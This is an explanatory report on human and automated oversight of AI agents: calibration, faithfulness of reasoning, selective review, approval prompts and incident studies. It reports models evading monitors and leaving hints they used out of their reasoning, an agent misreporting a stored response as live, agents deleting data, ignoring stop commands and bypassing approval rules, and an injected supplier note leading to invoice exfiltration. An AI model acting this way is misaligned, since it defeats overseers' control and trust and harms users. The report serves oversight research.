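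### Choices that nobody complains about

FeedbackTrace leaves out the assumptions that are hardest for reviewers to spot, because users complain only about what they notice. The teacher who bought tickets for fifty children discovered the assumption about residency at the ticket desk, after the session had ended, so the record of her session would contain no complaint.

Another test by Sun and colleagues, SpecGAP, avoids this problem. They deleted 484 requirements from the documents for 100 programming tasks but left the finished code unchanged. Models had to find important behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specified. The main score combines the share of missing requirements found with the share of findings that were correct, much like disclosure recall and precision. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.49 when models searched the code directly and from 0.22 to 0.56 with EBG.

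Agents can also fail to notice such a gap before they act. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents separately rate their doubt about whether their next action was right and whether the user had fully specified the goal. This is close to the distinction between errors and assumptions. If an agent's doubt about the request reached 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, it had to ask a question.

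Half the requests lacked important details. A household task might say only "put a mug somewhere", while a shopping request might omit the colour or material. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48 percent of the incomplete household tasks but only 11 percent of the incomplete shopping tasks. GLM-4.7 did better, asking in 61 percent of the household tasks and 83 percent of the shopping tasks. The other three models, like GPT-5.1, asked less often about incomplete shopping requests than about household ones, perhaps because a request to find a shirt under a certain price, or to compare the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes, looks complete.

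### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A log can show that an agent used $30 as the youth price, but the reason is harder to establish. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely to follow what came before. So it might accompany a guess of $30 with "Youth tickets usually cost about three quarters of the adult price", whether or not it used that rule.

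*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) reviews several experiments on this topic. In one type, researchers put a hint in the question and see whether the model uses it to reach its answer. A 2025 study found that, in most cases, reasoning models did not mention the hints they had used. In another type, researchers cut short or corrupt the model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the missing or corrupted part.

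Reasoning text can still be useful despite these findings, because a model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, and those steps can reveal a mistake. Chang and Chang also accept that research on models' internal workings has found evidence of planning, but they argue that training does not require a model to describe its internal process accurately, and that a reader cannot check the description against that process.

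Developers also use reasoning text to look for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect misbehaviour from that text. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes this finding to OpenAI's safety overview.

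According to OpenAI's overview, models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

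The Astra findings are about detecting deliberate evasion, which is different from noticing an unlisted assumption about ticket prices, so they do not measure how well Astra discloses its choices. But they are a reason not to assume that reasoning text will become more informative as models improve. Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation that does not appear in its reasoning text. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow its precedent and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

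### Measuring confidence

A reviewer could manage with incomplete explanations if agents at least knew when they were likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group with its actual success rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 30 points |
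| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks:

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22

A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50 percent confidence also scores 0, but its confidence ratings don't help a reviewer decide which results to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

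In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' confidence estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before the run | AUROC afterwards |
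|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Estimates made before the run did this slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences are not statistically significant. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82 percent, but the solution failed. The people who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI because the process seemed reasonable may have made a similar mistake.

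Confidence estimates made during the run were little better. Confidence fell during 71 percent of GPT-5.2 Codex's tasks and 97 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. A warning based on falling confidence would therefore have interrupted many successful runs.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Being able to run tests would probably also help. The problem also occurs outside programming. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed data analyses and predicted how often a rerun with slightly different choices would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual reruns was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it didn't, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. An agent's own estimate is therefore a poor substitute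 for running the alternative analyses.

Training can improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that learned to predict whether its whole run at a simulated household task would succeed. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to less than 0.12. It mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail, and was less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Its predictions would therefore help someone decide which tasks to delegate, but a reviewer with a finished result needs to know whether that particular attempt succeeded.

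### How uncertainty adds up over a run

Even a well-calibrated agent has to combine its doubts about individual steps. Let c₁ be the probability that the first step is right, c₂ the probability that the second is right if the first was, and so on. The probability that all n steps are right is then

P = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This formula gave the earlier figure of about a 60 percent chance that all fifty steps are correct when each has a 99 percent chance of being correct. Small calibration errors also build up. If an agent reports 99 percent confidence in each step but the true chance is 95 percent, the chance that all fifty are correct is about 8 percent.

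Multiplying an agent's confidence figures understates the chance that all its results are right if the figures reflect the same uncertainty. Suppose the aquarium agent is 70 percent sure of the youth price and uses it in four calculations, reporting 70 percent confidence in each. If the arithmetic is correct, only the price can be wrong, so the chance that all four results are right is 70 percent. Multiplying the four figures would give 24 percent.

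The product is also too pessimistic about the final answer if the agent can correct its mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong page and then finds the right one has made an error but can still give the right answer. But the product leaves out any doubt that the agent never recorded, such as doubt about where the family lives.

Matsnev's results point to another problem. In the household tasks, multiplying GPT-5.1's step confidences seemed to predict success very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. But when Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed runs tended to be longer, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step. The method was largely counting steps. (Matsnev's formula includes an adjustment that should cancel most of this effect, but the results suggest that the calculation used the plain product.)

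### Tying claims to the log

Logs are the best protection against reports of things that did not happen. In the Codex task with the stored response, the log contained no live request, so a program could have rejected the claim that the service had responded. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest further checks, such as replaying a run to see whether it gives the same result and testing whether facts that should stay constant have changed. For example, a shopping agent's budget should not change during a run unless the user changes it.

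Checks on an agent's claims about what it did have to use the log itself, unlike the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study, which repeated the agent's false claims. Even an accurate log is much less useful for finding omissions, because it can contain thousands of true entries without showing which ones the user would care about. It also can't be used to determine why the agent made a choice.

### Records with fields to fill in

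Chang and Chang propose a stricter format, TRACE, with separate fields for what an agent claimed, what kind of reasoning the claim needs, the evidence, the tests, what failed, what is missing and the verdict. The type of claim determines the standard it must meet, so a claim that one thing causes another needs more support than a claim that they occur together. An agent must write a record with a verdict before it saves something to memory, approves a plan or makes any other lasting change.

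For the aquarium task, the claim might be that a youth ticket costs $30. The evidence field would be empty, the missing item would be a page showing the price, and the verdict would be to wait. A program can check whether the evidence field is empty and whether a cited page contains "$30", but similar checks are much harder to run on a paragraph of prose.

Chang and Chang illustrate the idea with a flood rescue. A forecasting model gives a plan a high chance of success, but its other scores show that the forecast has little support. The system postpones the decision and requests a drone observation. It then adds a revised claim without deleting the old one and approves a different route.

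The example is hypothetical, and Chang and Chang have not yet tested the complete system. They present TRACE as a way to record reasoning and do not claim that it improves the reasoning. An agent could fill a field with a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. A required field for missing information may prompt the agent to look for gaps, but it will not record an assumption that it never recognised as a claim.

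### Having another model write the disclosure

Having a separate model check the work avoids the agent's bias toward its own work, but that model may miss the same errors. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, before the programming tasks began, the three models agreed on whether the outcome would be success or failure in 87 percent of cases. Only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a result is right.

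The second model's instructions also matter. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell equally for right and wrong solutions, so the model became less confident overall but no better at recognising errors. For the other two models, confidence fell more when the solution was wrong, but those differences could be due to chance. The search for bugs also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

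Sun and colleagues tried a related approach by adding a review procedure to Codex. It prompts the agent to look for unresolved choices before carrying out a plan, and for changed methods and unsupported conclusions before reporting. Codex has to inspect the evidence before recording its assessment. With the procedure, it told the user about the problem in all five test cases. In the case with the stored response, for instance, it corrected its claim and said the live connection remained unverified. However, each case had only one run with the procedure and one without, and Codex was still reviewing its own work, so the improvement may have come from the prompts and the evidence tools.

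A separate model could combine these methods by checking reported actions against the log, filling in a structured record and searching for unresolved choices. In the aquarium task, if the model found a box for Washington residents in a screenshot and nothing in the request about where the family lives, it could add the question of whether they live in Washington, which the agent never asked.

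## Whether reviewers can check only part of the work

Reviewers already don't read every step of every run. Selective intervention means choosing which steps to check by risk or uncertainty. This saves a lot of time if someone can tell in advance which steps are riskiest. Otherwise, reviewers miss errors in the steps they skip.

### Deciding whether to review a step

The earlier formula for deciding whether to check an answer also works for a single step. If p is the chance of an error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if it goes through and c the cost of the review, the step is worth reviewing when

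p × d × L > c

Suppose a mistake would cost $500 (L), a review takes $2 worth of time (c), and reviewers catch half of the errors in the steps they check (d = 0.5). If a step has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, reviewing it is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $500, or $5, so the reviewer should check it. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the review is worth only 50 cents and the reviewer should skip it. The break-even chance is c / (d × L), or 0.8 percent.

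A run might have fifty steps, five with a 2 percent chance of error each and 45 with a 0.2 percent chance each. Reviewing them all costs $100 and saves $47.50 on average, while reviewing only the five riskier steps costs $10 and saves $25. The selective review is better value, but a reviewer who follows the rule perfectly will never look at the other 45 steps, which contain 47 percent of the expected errors.

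As with single answers, an explanation can change the reviewer's estimate of p, though not the real p, and it can raise d or lower c. In this example, lowering c would help more than raising d. Even a reviewer who caught every error would gain only $1 from checking a step with a 0.2 percent chance of error, and the check costs $2. If a linked screenshot cut that cost to 40 cents, the check would be worth making. The reviewer can also learn from an explanation how large L is, for instance that tickets are non-refundable, but reducing L takes something like an undo button.

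The rule works only if the estimate of p is roughly right. If an agent estimates a step's chance of error at 0.2 percent when the true chance is 2 percent, the reviewer skips a check worth $5. This could happen often, because agents were poorly calibrated in the tests described earlier. The rule also ignores the cost of rejecting correct steps, which can be large when errors are rare.

### Errors outside the flagged steps

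Reviewers usually need a program, or the agent itself, to flag the steps worth checking. Suppose the flagged steps contain 70 percent of the errors, and reviewers catch 54 percent of the errors they inspect, the rate implied by the 13 of 24 wrong answers that Magentic-UI's users caught. Overall, they catch

0.70 × 0.54 = 0.378

or 38 percent of the errors. To match a full review that catches 54 percent, they would have to catch 0.54 / 0.70, or 77 percent, of the errors in the flagged steps. If the flags covered only half of all errors, even perfect reviewers could not match the full review.

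Flags look better when time is short. Suppose 1,000 steps contain 20 errors, and the flags mark 200 steps that contain 14 of them. A full review takes 1,000 checks to catch about 11 errors, while a review of the flagged steps takes 200 checks to catch 7 or 8. Reviewers could spend five times as long on each flagged step in the same total time. We don't know whether they would then catch 77 percent of the errors in those steps, which would match the full review. They might look harder because they expect an error, but 186 of the 200 flags would be false alarms, and reviewers may learn to dismiss them.

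Current models may flag far fewer than 70 percent of the errors. In the disclosure test by Sun and colleagues, GLM-5.3 flagged only 54 percent of the records that contained a decision worth disclosing. If it also flagged only 54 percent of errors, reviewers who caught 54 percent of the flagged errors would catch 29 percent of all errors. GPT-5.6 Luna missed few of the records that contained such a decision but also flagged most of the others, so its flags would hardly reduce how much reviewers have to read.

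### Asking before acting

The easiest way to check some assumptions is to ask the user before the run. A family, for example, needs only a few seconds to say where it lives, and will almost certainly be right. But the agent first has to detect that this information is missing.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested agents on programming tasks whose instructions lacked important details. In the researchers' design, one agent edits the code while another looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a standard single agent.

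A blog post about the paper, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that the same model solved 54.8 percent of the tasks when it could not ask questions and 70.4 percent when it had full instructions. The questions therefore closed almost the whole gap. The two-agent design asked questions on 68.8 percent of the tasks, about three each time. The post's figures imply that the share of those tasks solved rose from 44 percent without questions to 66 percent with them. The design solved 77 percent of the tasks where it asked nothing, about the same as the model that could not ask (78 percent), so it seems to have identified the tasks it could handle without asking.

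The design needed about 14 questions for each additional task it solved. With another model, Kimi K2.6, it solved the same share of tasks but asked more than three times as many questions. Every task also had a complete version, so the answers existed, but a real user may be away from the computer or may not have decided on an answer yet.

The post also summarises ClarEval, a test in which researchers made 750 programming problems ambiguous in three ways. The baseline success rate fell from 89 percent with clear instructions to 9 percent with ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.1 asked the largest share of the necessary questions, about 75 percent. These tests cover software tasks, and a missing address in a request about aquarium passes may be harder to notice than an undefined term in a programming problem.

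Asking first also can't deal with problems that arise later, such as the missing youth price.

### Pausing before an irreversible step, or listing choices afterwards

If the agent pauses just before it buys the passes, the reviewer can use everything the run has turned up and can still avoid the loss. Once the agent has acted, a review can only save what is recoverable. If r is the recoverable share of the loss, the rule becomes

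p × d × r × L > c

For non-refundable passes, r is zero, and a list of assumptions shown after the purchase is useless, however clear it is. If the agent only reports a saving and buys nothing, r is 1, and the family loses nothing by reading the list at the end. Listing choices afterwards therefore suits research tasks. The evidence that such a list helps people catch errors is weak, since the linked checklist in the Magentic-UI study did not raise the number caught.

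*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how much one intervention at such a pause can achieve. Small language models did office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. A supervisor followed a recording of each run. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund, cancellation or email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and did not know whether the run would fail. All the supervisors were AI models, so the results do not show what people would do.

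To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the chosen action, carried out the replacement and let the same worker continue from there, five times in all. They then did the same with the worker's original action:

Net score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action − 5 points

If the worker succeeds in four of five attempts after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the score is 80 − 20 − 5, or 55 points. A supervisor gets a negative score if it ruins a run that would have succeeded, and zero if it never intervenes.

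| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect on failing runs, in points | Intervened in succeeding runs | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

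The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 points. Much of the difficulty was in choosing an effective correction and making it while it could still work. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early with an instruction to read something, such as a document or an order, but the worker could still make the same mistake afterwards. When the same model was given the complete runs and told that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference.

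Unneeded interventions did almost no damage, because the workers usually completed the task anyway. In a real shop, they might do more. Failing runs also made up 71 percent of the test, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working system. If only 5 percent of runs failed and the supervisors behaved the same way, GPT-6 Luna's average net score would fall from 19.7 points to 0.6, because most of its interventions would interrupt runs that were going well.

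The supervisor could intervene at an average of 17 points per run. A person in that role could therefore face 17 approval requests per run, even though the agent would ask only about irreversible actions.

### What developers and other users do in practice

Developers who regularly use coding agents at work have had to find their own ways to limit how much they check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. Much of the developers' effort thus went into preventing errors rather than finding them later.

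The researchers describe the developers' aim as "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests make c very small, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants left most of the hidden defects in code that had passed its checks. We can't tell from the interviews how many errors the developers missed in the same way. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. All 17 were heavy users at well-resourced firms, so less experienced people probably struggle more.

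Many agents rely on users to approve their actions, which can lead to approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and the paper explains that they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes problems.

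Companies have tried to reduce the number of approval requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, makes 84 percent fewer requests when it works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the system approves actions automatically. A user would get 16 requests instead of 100 and could spend about six times as long on each. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure how many harmful actions are caught. The protection also depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

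*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to either approve actions themselves or let a language model approve them. Users may have little or no control over how that model decides.

A system could also learn from a user's past approvals which requests to skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A system trained on such approvals would treat them as evidence of trust, even for actions the user never considered. In terms of the rule, it would mistake a low d for a low p.

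### Interventions that come too late

Incident reports show what happens when nobody checks the right step in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases. It separates low-autonomy incidents, where the user takes part in each contribution the system makes, from high-autonomy ones, where the agent works on its own between contacts with the user. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve ordinary chatbots. An incident can count under several headings.

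| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

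In one of the late cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read a trace or live display and reacted in that time, so only a limit or a pause before the deletion would have worked. In another incident, a user saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. It kept going, and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

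Pauses for human approval can also fail if the agent can bypass them. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The counts don't show how common each failure is, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from their relative size. The databases contain only what people noticed and reported. The search also missed some of those reports. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed more than 200 in total. But the reports do establish that late and failed interventions happen with real products.

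### When every step looks harmless

A more basic objection to checking single steps is that harm may come from a combination of steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Judged by itself, the step has a p close to zero, so a reviewer following the rule would skip it.

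Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 such requests, six harmful and six harmless. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different display. One group saw a short description of the action, and another saw its exact details. A third group also saw the user's original restriction and a full chronological log. The last group saw the same facts as the third, arranged around the consequence, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and links to the supporting steps. The d′ values are calculated from the paper's counts.

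| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 1.60 | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 1.77 | 33 s |

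People who saw the history approved far fewer harmful requests than people who saw only a short description. They also refused somewhat more harmless requests, so greater suspicion may explain part of the difference. The rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but each value has a standard error of about 0.2. The benefit of arranging the facts around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, people with that display approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

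Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. The extra refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rarer. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful, approving it costs $500, and refusing a harmless request costs $20 in delay. Compared with the short description, the consequence display would save $1.54 per request by preventing harmful approvals and lose $1.15 by causing more refusals of harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the losses would exceed the savings.

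The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences, but a real system would have to work these out. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records the agent's actions and tracks which files come from which others, without relying on the agent's account. It detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the request itself and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed its record of the accumulated state, it detected only 16 of those 80. This strongly supports the objection, at least for a program that judges each action by itself.

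The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one test agent, it reduced the runs in which the agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor did much worse with incomplete records, detecting 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. The agents were small models and the researchers wrote the attacks, so these rates may not apply to other systems.

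Hossain and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that the monitor blocks clear violations and sends people the cases where evidence is missing. Reviewers would then get fewer requests and a specific gap to look into. The researchers have not tested this arrangement with people, or whether reviewers notice when the monitor's statement is wrong. Their consequence display gave no advantage over the log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with either display, perhaps because one sentence was too short to explain how the data had passed from file to file.
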